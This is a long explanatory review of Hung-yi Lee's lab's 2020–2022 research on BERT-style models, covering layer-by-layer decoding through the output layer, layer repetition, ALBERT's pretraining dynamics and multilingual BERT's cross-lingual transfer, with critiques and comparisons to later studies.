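# Hung-yi Lee's lab on how pretrained language models learn and generalize

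## The lab, masked language models, and reading BERT's layers through its output layer

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by filling in words hidden in ordinary text. People then adapt it to tasks such as sorting film reviews or answering questions about a passage. Between January 2020 and early 2022, Hung-yi Lee of National Taiwan University and a few of his students published papers on what BERT-style models learn from filling in words, when in training they learn it, and why it helps with tasks, languages and even kinds of data that look nothing like the training text.

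Students led the papers and Lee was the senior author. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Further Boosting BERT-based Models by Duplicating Existing Layers*, examined BERT layer by layer. They posted the paper in January 2020 without naming a conference. In October 2020 Cheng-Han Chiang followed ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, through its training, and Chi-Liang Liu, Tsung-Yuan Hsu and Yung-Sung Chuang asked in two papers why a BERT trained on 104 languages transfers skills from one language to another. Both papers built on *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* by Hsu, Liu and Lee (2019), which appeared at the EMNLP-IJCNLP conference in Hong Kong in November 2019. Wei-Tsung Kao's paper on using BERT for proteins, DNA and music followed in March 2021, and Chiang's work on training with artificial data ran from late 2020 to early 2022.

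These analyses of language models are not presented as safety research. Lee teaches the ALBERT, multilingual and protein results in *Self-Supervised Learning*, the slides for his 2021 Mandarin-language course, and credits the students by name.

### How BERT works, with one sentence

Kao and Wu use a line from a film review as their example: "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements." BERT first splits the line into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. "Lyrical" is one token, while "bittersweet" seems to become three (bitter, sw and eet). Each token then gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller standard version. At this starting point, which researchers call layer 0, the vector for "mix" contains no information about the words around it.

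The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Each layer takes in the vectors of the whole sentence and computes a new one for each token, mixing in information from the other tokens. This new vector is the token's hidden state at that layer.

BERT's first, long round of training is called pretraining. A program hides some tokens, say "lyrical", and BERT has to predict them from the words on both sides. The output layer takes the top layer's hidden state at the gap and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. If the probability of "lyrical" is too low, training adjusts the weights to raise it. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. Nobody has to label the text, so the training data can be huge. Lee puts BERT's at more than three billion words.

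After pretraining, a researcher fine-tunes the model by replacing its output layer with a small new classifier and training the model further on labelled examples of one task, such as review sentences marked positive or negative. This task, SST-2, is one of nine in GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks that researchers commonly used to evaluate such models.

ALBERT follows the same design as BERT but has far fewer parameters. ALBERT-base applies one set of layer weights twelve times in a row, whereas BERT-base has a separate set for each of its twelve layers.

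### Reading every layer without training a probe

Researchers usually find out what a layer contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something like each word's part of speech from the layer's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contained that information. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken and Löser (2019) probed BERT this way and concluded that its layers go through phases resembling the steps of a traditional language-processing pipeline.

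But a probe is also trained, and with enough capacity and labelled examples it may learn to predict parts of speech from little more than the identity of the word. A high score then reflects the probe more than BERT. Kao and colleagues raise this worry and cite John Hewitt and Percy Liang's "control tasks", which measure how much a probe can learn on its own by training it on arbitrary labels.

Their way around it was to train nothing. BERT already owns a device that turns hidden states into tokens, namely its output layer. In pretraining the output layer only ever gets hidden states from the top of the stack. Kao and Wu fed it the hidden states of every other layer as well, took the highest-scoring token at each position, and counted how often that token matched the one in the input. They hid no words in these tests, because sentences in fine-tuning tasks have no gaps either. (They describe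 the output layer as a linear classifier. In BERT it is really a small two-layer network with a nonlinear step, so it has slightly more power to tidy up an odd vector than the description suggests.)

On SST-2, most intermediate layers of most of the models gave back more than 80% of the input tokens. Layer 0 and BERT-large were the exceptions. Here is what several layers of a twelve-layer model made of the review line:

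| Layer | Decoded line |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | ningtonme s a bittersweettrix lyrical mixfine elements, |
| Layer 2 | itist s a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements, |
| Layer 4 | it was s aconsweet and lyrical mix of elements. |
| Layer 8 | it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements. |
| Layer 11 | album's a bitter souleet and lyrical mix of elements. |
| Layer 12 | 's a sadseet and lyrical mix of elements. |

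At layer 0, the mistakes fall on small words and punctuation, while "lyrical" and "elements" are already recovered. Near the top, the mistakes are closer in meaning to the original, such as "sad" in place of "bitter". The first word is missing at layer 12. Over the whole dataset, the output layer recovered the first word only 59% of the time, and Kao and colleagues did not explain why. They also found that fine-tuning affected only the last few layers.

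They concluded that hidden states keep the identity of their word through nearly all the layers, contrary to the common view that lower layers represent words and higher layers represent abstractions. They also concluded that each layer changes its input very little.

The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. The test measures only which token scores highest. A hidden state can change a lot and still score highest for "lyrical", as long as it changes in directions that don't affect the output layer's scores. Information about syntax or sentiment could accumulate in those directions without lowering accuracy.

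Skip connections alone cannot guarantee the reconstruction. A BERT layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so some trace of the original vector passes through every layer. But Kao and colleagues point out that BERT-large has the same skip connections as BERT-base and still does much worse, especially in its early layers. And if the output layer were simply picking up the untouched input vector, layer 0 should be the easiest to read, but it is among the hardest.

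The reply is weaker than it looks, though. Kao and Wu used a version of BERT-large that was pretrained with whole words hidden, whereas standard BERT's pretraining may hide only part of a word. Their two models therefore differ in training as well as size, and either difference could explain the gap. Even if the reply shows that the proposed cause is not sufficient, that cause may still be necessary. An untrained BERT, or one without skip connections, would have been a better control.

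### Running some layers twice

If a layer hardly changes its input, running it a second time should do little harm. Kao and colleagues first tested this without further training. They extended BERT-base to 15 layers by copying its first three, and they applied ALBERT's single set of layer weights more times. They checked whether the output layer could still recover the sentence from the top layer of the deeper model. BERT-base remained accurate with several copied layers, and ALBERT-base with about six extra applications of its weights. ALBERT-large, designed to apply its weights 24 times, remained accurate even at 50. The two largest ALBERT models deteriorated sooner.

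They then fine-tuned the taller models on three tasks. In SQuAD 2.0, the model answers a question about a passage, and the F1 score measures the overlap between its answer and the right one. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 is the review task. For each task, the table compares each original model with the best of the taller versions that Kao and colleagues list.

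| Model | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | SNLI (accuracy) | SST-2 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.06 → 76.80 | 89.56 → 89.61 | 91.32 → 90.66 |
| BERT-large | 84.68 → 84.44 | 91.84 → 91.94 | 93.62 → 93.35 |
| ALBERT-base | 80.47 → 81.56 | 90.71 → 90.90 | 93.14 → 93.19 |
| ALBERT-large | 84.75 → 85.37 | 91.45 → 91.69 | 94.56 → 94.44 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 87.60 → 87.89 | 92.33 → 92.36 | 95.00 → 95.44 |
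| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.36 → 89.49 | 93.34 → 93.49 | 96.89 → 97.03 |

The largest gain is about one F1 point, for ALBERT-base on SQuAD. SNLI moves by a quarter of a point at most, and SST-2 goes up for some models and down for others. (The table omits one figure, 94.36 on SNLI for ALBERT-large with 25 layers. It would beat every other model in the paper, and it is identical to the SST-2 score printed next to it, so it is almost certainly a slip.)

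BERT's gains may come from having more weights to train, since the copied layer in the 13-layer model has its own weights, which can diverge from the original's during fine-tuning. Extra weights can't fully explain the gains, though, because ALBERT's extra rounds add none and its gains on SQuAD are no smaller. Those rounds do add computation. Going from 12 rounds to 20 increases the computation needed to run ALBERT-base by two thirds, and Kao and colleagues did not examine what other uses of that computation could have achieved.

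A bigger problem is that they trained each taller model once and each original three times, then compared the best of the single runs with the average of the three. That comparison would favour the taller models even if the added layers did nothing. The 13-layer BERT-base, for example, is the best of three versions with different layers copied. According to the paper, they picked it by its score on the development sets, the labelled data reserved for tuning. Those appear to be the same scores that the paper reports, at least for SQuAD. However, they tuned the training settings only for the originals and reused them for the taller models, which works against their method.

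Ensembles, which add up the predictions of several models, allow a somewhat fairer comparison because three taller models are compared with three originals. For BERT-base, the taller models score 77.86 F1 and the originals 77.01. For ALBERT-base there is no gain, with 82.02 for the taller models and 82.04 for the originals. The paper reaches 82.30 with ALBERT-base, but that compares seven models against three. Overall, the results suggest that extra rounds seldom hurt on SQuAD and may help a little. A difference of one F1 point between single runs is too little evidence for a much stronger conclusion.

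No taller version of BERT-large beat the original on SQuAD, and BERT-large was also the model whose layers could not be read through its output layer. Kao and colleagues connect the two results, which makes sense, but the evidence for the connection comes from one unusual model.

### The logit lens

Most researchers know this method as the logit lens, a name from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who applied GPT-2's final output step to its middle layers. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) Kao and colleagues were some months earlier. Their paper dates from January 2020, while the post's examples use the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which came out that May. Nostalgebraist described the observation as one they had "not seen made elsewhere".

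What the two found looks contradictory at first. In BERT the middle layers decode to the input. In GPT-2 they almost never do: the early layers give nonsense or crude candidates for the next word, the middle layers give a fair candidate, and the later ones refine it. Yet both models have skip connections, so GPT-2 is better evidence than BERT-large that skip connections by themselves do not keep the input legible. (It does not vanish. An addendum to the post shows the input token often ranking in the hundreds or thousands, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.)

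The difference arises because GPT-2 must output the next token, while BERT, given a sentence with no masked tokens, only has to output the token it already has. BERT's input and answer are therefore the same, so the experiment behind the 80% figure cannot distinguish a layer that still retains the input from one that has already computed the answer. Masking "lyrical" and finding the first layer where it appears would have distinguished them.

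Skip connections are probably part of why the trick works in both models. According to *interpreting GPT*, they make it easy for a network to keep one coordinate system from its first layer to its last, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, encourages the network to spread its computation over many small steps.

Later studies found the method less dependable than the BERT results suggest. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions from BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the method seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because different layers may represent the same feature differently. The paper instead trains a small translator for each layer, which brings back some of the training that Kao and Wu wanted to avoid. In large multilingual models, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*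 (2025) gets readable tokens from the middle layers onward but much less from the early ones, and *The Latin Substrate* (2026) restricts its analysis to the last ten layers for the same reason. Nobody has overturned the BERT-base result, but readable early layers seem peculiar to a model whose output reproduces its input.

Researchers still read a model's intermediate states through its own output layer without training a probe. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) does this, as Kao and colleagues did, and then alters those states to test whether the model's later computation depends on them. Kao and colleagues did not alter the states, so they show that word identity is present in BERT's middle layers but not that BERT uses it.

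### Repeating layers in larger models

By 2020, *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking* (2019) had already proposed copying trained layers to build a deeper network, as a way to reduce the compute needed for pretraining. *UpLoop* (2026) also copies layers and then trains the copies separately, much as Kao and Wu did with BERT. Copying layers in a finished model is harder to justify, and recent evidence on it is mixed.

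Repeating a pretrained model's layers without further training usually makes it perform worse. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of layers three times in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, trying every start and end point. Every version scored below the original on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and some fell nearly to chance. Averaging the repeated states with the original one undid the harm and raised the score from 68.75 to 69.53, a gain well within the error bars.

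Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, offer an explanation. The layers above a block have learned to receive the result of one pass, and a second full pass overshoots it. So they take smaller steps. If g is the block and K the number of passes, each pass moves the state x only a fraction of the way:

x_next = (1 − 1/K) · x + (1/K) · g(x)

Using refinements of this idea, they raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro by 2.64 points. Repeating too many layers can hurt, however. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, gently repeating four middle layers raised the average score over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, but repeating six lowered it by 0.82, and repeating all 28 lowered it by almost 28. ALBERT-large's result at 50 rounds is very different, but ALBERT applied one set of weights repeatedly throughout its pretraining, and recovering an input sentence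 is much easier than MMLU-Pro.

Kao and Wu proposed repeating layers and then fine-tuning. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested a modern version of this more strictly in *There Is No Free Loop*. They compared each model with repeated layers to a control trained on the same data, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but without repetition. On two mathematics benchmarks, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, rose from 44.2% to 48.3%, and it stayed ahead when the control could use the same amount of computation in other ways. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters gained nothing. Kao and Wu's results show a similar pattern, with ALBERT-base gaining most on SQuAD and ALBERT-xxlarge least, though differences that small could easily be noise.

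Their rule of thumb of copying layers from the front of the stack, which gave their best results for BERT, has held up less well. Chen and colleagues and Lys and colleagues both settled on the middle layers, and *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating middle blocks consistently helped models that had grown deeper during training.

The null result for larger models may not last either. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) lets each repeated layer draw directly on the outputs of earlier passes, and reports consistent gains for six pretrained models on nine mathematics and coding benchmarks. If those gains hold up against twins like Sukthanker and Cameron's, the larger models could use the extra depth, and plain repetition was a poor way to add it.

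## What ALBERT learned and forgot during pretraining

Kao and Wu examined models whose pretraining had already finished. To study the process itself, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, pretrained their own ALBERT and saved about a thousand checkpoints, copies of the model's weights at different points in training. They compare pretraining to the growth of an embryo and call a pretrained model "totipotent", like a cell that can still give rise to every type of cell in the body, because people can fine-tune it for many tasks.

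The lab chose ALBERT largely because its shared weights keep it small. ALBERT-base has 12 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million, so a thousand copies take up far less storage. The training text was 16GB from English Wikipedia and the books of Project Gutenberg. Pretraining ran for 1 million steps, each updating the weights once on a batch of 512 text sequences. It took eight days on one Cloud TPU v3, Google's hardware for training neural networks, and cost about $700.

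As a check, they also pretrained a BERT and an ELECTRA, which learns to spot tokens that another network has swapped in. Both models showed trends broadly similar to ALBERT's, but they tested factual knowledge only in ALBERT. They pretrained each model only once, so the curves could look somewhat different with other random starting weights.

### Function words first

The first experiment tested reconstruction and prediction. Chiang and colleagues used the same reconstruction test as Kao and Wu, but only on the top layer's hidden states. In the prediction test, they masked a whole word and counted the answer as right only if every piece of the word matched.

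ALBERT learned to reconstruct function words such as determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. It learned to predict masked tokens in a similar order, but more slowly and less accurately. The plots divide each curve by its final accuracy, so they show how soon ALBERT approached that accuracy for each part of speech, not how accurate it was.

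Word frequency is an alternative explanation for this order. "The" appears in almost every sentence and a given surname rarely does, so a model that simply learned common tokens first would produce much the same order. The verb forms fit this explanation, since ALBERT learned forms like "walks" first and forms like "walking" last, matching the average frequency of words in each form.

To test it, Chiang and colleagues grouped tokens by frequency alone. ALBERT learned the 50th to 99th most common tokens clearly sooner than rarer ones. But the researchers could not tell whether it learned the tokens ranked 300 to 349 before the much rarer ones ranked 1,550 to 1,599. They concluded that frequency and part of speech both affect when ALBERT learns a token. That is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it, because it never compares nouns and verbs that are equally common. Names also tend to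 split into more pieces than function words, which makes them harder to match exactly, regardless of what the model knows about them.

Another problem with using a model's output tokens to date what it learns is that the output layer is still learning too. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave "The keys to the cabinet" to an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B, an open model with published checkpoints. It ranked "is" above "are". When they passed the same hidden state through the finished model's output layer, "are" ranked higher. The hidden state already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early output layer could not yet express it. Some of the order in ALBERT's curves may likewise come from the output layer, though nobody has run this comparison on ALBERT.

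### Grammar, meaning and layers that share weights

Probes avoid that problem because they read the hidden states directly. Chiang and colleagues trained linear probes for four tasks: part of speech, constituents (what type of phrase a group of words forms), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic roles (who did what to whom). In layer 8, scores on all four rose together, mostly within the first 100,000 steps. The part-of-speech and constituent scores then stopped improving. The semantic role score peaked at around 150,000 steps and then fell slightly.

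Keeping the probes linear was sensible. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found in a pilot that small neural-network probes scored much higher than linear ones even on a model with random weights, so such probes would not have detected most of the learning.

Liu and colleagues also tracked what a model learned during pretraining, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, 205GB of text and a much wider set of tests than the ALBERT study. Linear probes for linguistic information reached 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training. The model often improved as quickly on tests that needed no probe, such as whether it gave "these casseroles disgust Kayla" a higher score than "these casseroles disgusts Kayla". It took longer to learn facts and common sense, usually more than half of training, and it learned little or nothing on most of the reasoning tests.

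Larger models that predict the next token also learn grammar early. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025), Pythia-1B goes from near chance on subject–verb agreement after 128 million tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, out of the 286 billion tokens of training studied. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed checkpoints of the open models Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. Information about inflection, such as tense and number, settled early, while the models' representations of word identity kept changing.

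A probe's score can stay flat while the features a model uses change considerably. Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the hidden states of several checkpoints with one common list of features, and then estimated how much each feature contributed to correct agreement at each checkpoint. At 1 billion tokens, one useful feature in Pythia responded to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, another responded to plural nouns that refer to people. Other features became important only near the end of training, long after accuracy had levelled off. ALBERT's small decline on semantic roles could therefore mean that the information moved to another layer or took a form that a linear probe detects less well. Chiang and colleagues report the loss only for "particular layers".

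The lab's claim that ALBERT's later layers learn faster is harder to accept. Probes initially did worse on states near the output than on those near the input, but their results near the output then improved quickly and overtook the others. A diagonal attention pattern also appeared in layer 8 before layer 2, and in layer 1 last. But all of ALBERT's layers share the same weights, so at any training step layers 2 and 8 differ only in their input. As the shared weights improved, applying them eight times produced a readable result sooner than applying them twice. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that different layers learn at different speeds. BERT, whose layers have separate weights, would be the right model for testing that.

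### What longer pretraining adds to fine-tuning

Every 50,000 steps, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned the current checkpoint on eight of the nine GLUE tasks. The average score was 80.23 at 250,000 steps and 81.50 at 1 million. If cost is proportional to steps, the first 250,000 steps cost about $175, and the remaining 750,000, which raised the average by 1.27 points, cost about $525.

Most tasks were close to their final level by 250,000 steps. The exceptions were MNLI and QNLI, two language-inference tasks with about 393,000 and 104,000 training examples. Chiang and colleagues suggest that inference tasks benefit from longer pretraining when their training sets are large. Training-set size alone can't be the reason, since QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, has 363,000 examples and levelled off with the rest. The tasks in the average are also not fully independent,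 because fine-tuning for three of the smaller ones (RTE, STS-B and MRPC) started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI.

The comparison may understate how good a shorter run could be. ALBERT's standard training code gradually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to zero by the last step. At 250,000 steps, that decline has only begun. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) point out that such checkpoints can do worse than models trained on a complete shorter schedule, so they trained more than 100 models to the end of their schedules. Returns still diminished, with their 1-billion-parameter model improving from about 46% to 52% on a set of language tests as its training text grew from 20 to 80 billion tokens, then gaining less than a point from the next 80 billion. After further training on mathematics, some of its scores on other kinds of problem fell once pretraining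 went beyond 160 billion tokens.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a clearer decline. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it scored 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in OLMo-7B under the same conditions, with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

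They attribute this to longer-trained models being more sensitive to any change in their weights. In small models that they pretrained themselves, adding the same amount of random noise did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Eventually the added damage outweighs the gains from extra pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the sensitivity to the falling learning rate. Small updates let a model settle where its loss rises steeply in some directions, and fine-tuning then moves the weights in those directions, which raises the loss. If they are right, the training schedule matters as well as the number of tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this by showing that higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decline in the rate reduced later forgetting, even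 where they made the pretrained model worse.

ALBERT shows no such drop on GLUE, where its average score rose gradually. But each GLUE score measures performance on the task the model was just fine-tuned on, whereas much of the damage in OLMo-1B showed up on other tasks. Chiang and colleagues did not test what fine-tuning made ALBERT forget. The RoBERTa study did show one sign of trouble, a fall in the MNLI score towards the end of pretraining.

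### Facts kept, missed and lost

To test factual knowledge, Chiang and colleagues used fill-in prompts from earlier work by Fabio Petroni and others. The prompts covered 25 relations, each with one fixed sentence and single-token answers, and the researchers tested ALBERT every 50,000 pretraining steps. ALBERT learned which company makes a product and retained it, but never learned which religion people belong to. It learned what things are named after and later forgot much of it, and its accuracy on the language of written works kept going up and down.

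They illustrate this with two prompts, "Nokia Lumia 800 was produced by" and "Hamburg airport is named after", each followed by a masked token.

| Steps | Nokia prompt | Hamburg prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | nokia | it |
| 200,000 | nokia | hamburg |
| 500,000 | nokia | him |
| 1,000,000 | nokia | him |

(The relation codes printed above the two examples do not match the paper's own list, which is probably a slip.)

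The examples are weaker evidence than they look. Both questions contain their answers, so ALBERT could get them right by copying a name, without having learned anything about phones or airports. "Named after him" is also good English, and even true in a way, since the airport has been named after Helmut Schmidt, a former German chancellor, since 2016. The test looks only at the top-scoring token. If "hamburg" dropped to second place behind a pronoun, the fact counts as lost, although the only change may be in which wording ALBERT ranks first. Testing several phrasings of each question, or reporting the probability of "hamburg" at each checkpoint, would have helped to distinguish forgetting from a change in wording.

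More recent work shows that this worry is justified, because a model can fail to produce facts that are still at least partly in its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one new fact after another, then examined the facts on which the model later failed every question. The original statements of these facts kept a median 69% of the log-probability gained in training, and most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), OLMo 2 1B's recall of old facts collapsed when fine-tuning introduced new ones, then recovered without further training on the old ones.

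Chiang and colleagues also contradict themselves about the overall trend. According to the abstract, linguistic knowledge, world knowledge and performance on other tasks "do not generally improve as pretraining proceeds", but their list of findings includes a general gain in ALBERT's world knowledge, and its average GLUE score rises too. These statements are consistent only if the abstract means that improvement is uneven and slows down early. Liu and colleagues cite the abstract's claim as a finding that their own results contradict, and attribute the difference to their broader choice of tests. The choice of tests does matter, since RoBERTa's knowledge of facts from T-REx, the source of ALBERT's prompts, levels off quickly, while its knowledge of other kinds of facts keeps improving.

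The least secure claim is about why ALBERT lost knowledge. Chiang and colleagues inferred that its knowledge depends on the text it has seen recently and that it tends to forget what it saw long ago, but they did not record when each fact appeared in training. A rough calculation also counts against the idea. At about 200 million tokens per gigabyte, the 16GB corpus contains about 3.2 billion tokens. With ALBERT's usual sequences of 512 tokens, each step processes about 262,000 tokens, so the model sees the whole corpus about every 12,000 steps, or about 80 times during training. It would have seen every article about four times between one test of facts and the next. Recency could make scores fluctuate between checkpoints, but it can hardly explain why the Hamburg answer was wrong at both 500,000 steps and 1 million.

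Models do still forget over time, at least when they see a text only once. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with several thousand extra documents inserted, but otherwise with the same data in the same order, and compared it with the original run. Seeing a document once made the model assign its text a higher probability. About 68% of that effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

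Documents from early in the run left about as strong a trace in the finished model as late ones, although the model had learned and retained them differently. Training on an early document raised its log-probability by 0.084 per token, because the learning rate was high, but only 21% of that gain remained at the end. Late documents gained only 0.022 per token but kept 82% of it. In both cases, the remaining gain was about 0.018. Chiang and colleagues had argued that the final checkpoint alone is a poor guide to what a model knows, and relying on it here would be badly misleading.

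Repetition slows forgetting but doesn't stop it. In *Hubble* (2025), models saw some passages 256 times, and their memory of those passages still declined once the repeats ended. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tracked whole batches of training data and found that the benefit of seeing a batch faded until the model did no better on it than a model that had never seen it. Both studies measure memory of particular texts, and a model can forget a text while retaining the facts in it.

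*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest modern counterpart to ALBERT's fact test. Gottesman and colleagues pretrained models on Wikipedia and marked every mention of a person, place or thing, so they could tell which facts appeared in the training data between any two checkpoints. Their 1-billion-parameter model learned common facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot common ones more often. Even among facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times between two checkpoints, it forgot 5.2%. The model had seen those facts recently, so something other than time since exposure must have contributed to the forgetting. Gottesman and colleagues suspect that indirect wording is partly responsible, because the model did better on common facts when the text explicitly named both the subject and the answer.

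They also counted how often each answer switched between right and wrong during training. The more often an answer had switched, the more easily a contrary statement in the prompt could change it in the final model. This suggests that the model only slightly prefers unstable answers like Hamburg over the alternatives, so a small shift in the weights can change them. That would explain ALBERT's fluctuations without assuming that they depend on how long ago it read about Hamburg.

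### The other embryology

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Timaeus, has a very similar title to Chiang and colleagues' paper, but it neither cites that paper nor uses its methods. The two share only the comparison to embryology. Chiang and colleagues liken the pretrained model to a cell that can still become anything, but Wang and colleagues treat pieces of text as the cells and a map of how the model's parts respond to them as the body.

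To draw the map, they take an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and consider small changes to its weights. They measure whether changes that raise the model's overall loss also tend to make a given token harder to predict. If so, the head probably helps to predict that token. This gives each token in its context one number per head, called a susceptibility. A program then places tokens with similar susceptibilities near each other on a flat map.

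Their model has only two layers and 3 million parameters. At 900 training steps, the map is a thin, mixed-up band. By 17,500 steps it has thickened, as tokens that repeat an earlier pattern (the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat") separate from the rest. This coincides with the formation of the induction circuit, a known group of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. The map also has a "fin" that nobody had been looking for, made up of spaces sorted by how many spaces come before them. The layout was much the same in four training runs with different random starts, a check that the ALBERT study lacks. The fin may be largely due to a tokenizer that often leaves spaces as separate tokens. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method works on larger models.

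This work belongs to developmental interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as the study of the training process itself. Researchers in this field ask whether abilities appear in distinct stages and what has to form inside a model first. They rely much more on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics concerned with the shape of the loss around a solution, than on probes and benchmark scores. The ALBERT paper's influence has been in a different line of research. Liu and colleagues set out to extend it, and *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), a study of how knowledge and model components change over training, cites it.

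## Why multilingual BERT works across languages

The models in the experiments so far learned mainly from English text. Google also released a multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages without translations or labels showing which language each text was in. Yet people can fine-tune it on a task in one language and use it in another without any labelled examples in the second, which is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) fine-tuned the model to label parts of speech in Urdu, and it then labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, even though the two languages use different scripts. After fine-tuning on English, it labelled only 49% of Japanese words correctly.

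Hsu and colleagues tried a harder task, answering questions about a passage. After fine-tuning on English questions, multilingual BERT scored 78.8 F1 on Chinese questions, compared with 88.7 after fine-tuning on Chinese. QANet, an older model trained on Chinese, scored 78.1. To check whether multilingual BERT was only matching words in the question to words in the passage, they replaced each Chinese word with another Chinese word throughout. The English-trained model's score fell to 17.5. A model that only matched words could still have done so after the replacement, so multilingual BERT must also use what words mean. But the altered text is full of familiar words in misleading places, so the score may understate how much matching the model does on normal text.

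One explanation, suggested by Pires and colleagues, was that word pieces found in every language, such as numbers and web addresses, pull the words around them into a shared space. K, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) by pretraining BERTs on two languages at a time. They shifted the character codes of all the English text to create "Fake-English", which has English grammar but shares no word pieces with any other language. Removing the overlap lowered accuracy on XNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, by only 0.5 to 1.4 points in Spanish, Hindi and Russian. Depth mattered much more. With the total number of parameters held roughly constant, accuracy in Russian rose from 45.0% with one layer to 67.6% with 24. Similar structure between the languages also mattered. Fully scrambling the word order during pretraining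 lowered accuracy in Hindi from 59.6% to 43.1%, and pretraining on text that preserved only word frequencies left accuracy near the 33% expected from guessing.

### How much text and how much context

The lab asked whether older methods would transfer as well as BERT given the same training text. For *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?*, Chi-Liang Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, GloVe and Word2Vec from scratch on Wikipedia text in 15 languages. GloVe and Word2Vec learn from which words occur near each other and give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it is in. All three models used the same tokenizer and vectors of 768 numbers.

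Liu and colleagues used two tests, XNLI and word retrieval. Word retrieval ranks candidate words in another language by how similar their vectors are to a given word's vector. For BERT, they averaged each word's vectors across its contexts. The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over all tested words of 1 divided by the rank of the correct translation, so a perfect score is 1. If the correct translations of three words rank first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

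With 200,000 sentences per language, GloVe and Word2Vec beat BERT at word retrieval in every language, and BERT was no better overall on XNLI. With 1 million sentences per language, BERT was clearly better on both tests, while GloVe and Word2Vec gained much less from the extra text. Liu and colleagues then cut BERT's training text into pieces of 20 tokens, keeping the total amount the same. This removed most of the benefit of the larger dataset, but on the smaller dataset it improved word retrieval in several languages.

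They concluded that BERT needs both a lot of text and long contexts to learn to transfer. The evidence that it needs a lot of text is good, at least for this size of model. The need for long contexts is less certain, because cutting text into 20-token pieces changes more than the length of the context. Many sentences are longer than 20 tokens, so BERT would often have seen only part of a sentence. BERT also learns a separate vector for each position in its input, and here it never trained the ones after position 20. XNLI's sentence pairs are often longer than that, and fine-tuning could train the later positions only on English. It would have helped to keep the inputs at full length but stop tokens from attending outside their own 20-token block, and to end blocks at sentence boundaries where possible.

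Liu and colleagues also concluded that fixed word vectors can't match BERT even when given the same amount of text and context. But they tested long contexts, of 128 and 256 tokens, only with Word2Vec and only on the smaller dataset, where BERT had no advantage over fixed vectors.

The study identifies conditions for transfer but not the mechanism. One clue is that content words matched their translations better than function words did, with average MRRs of 0.511 and 0.459 across six languages. Function words may match less well because words like "the" and "of" seldom have a single exact counterpart. ALBERT learned function words first, so the words that are easiest to predict are not the ones that match best across languages.

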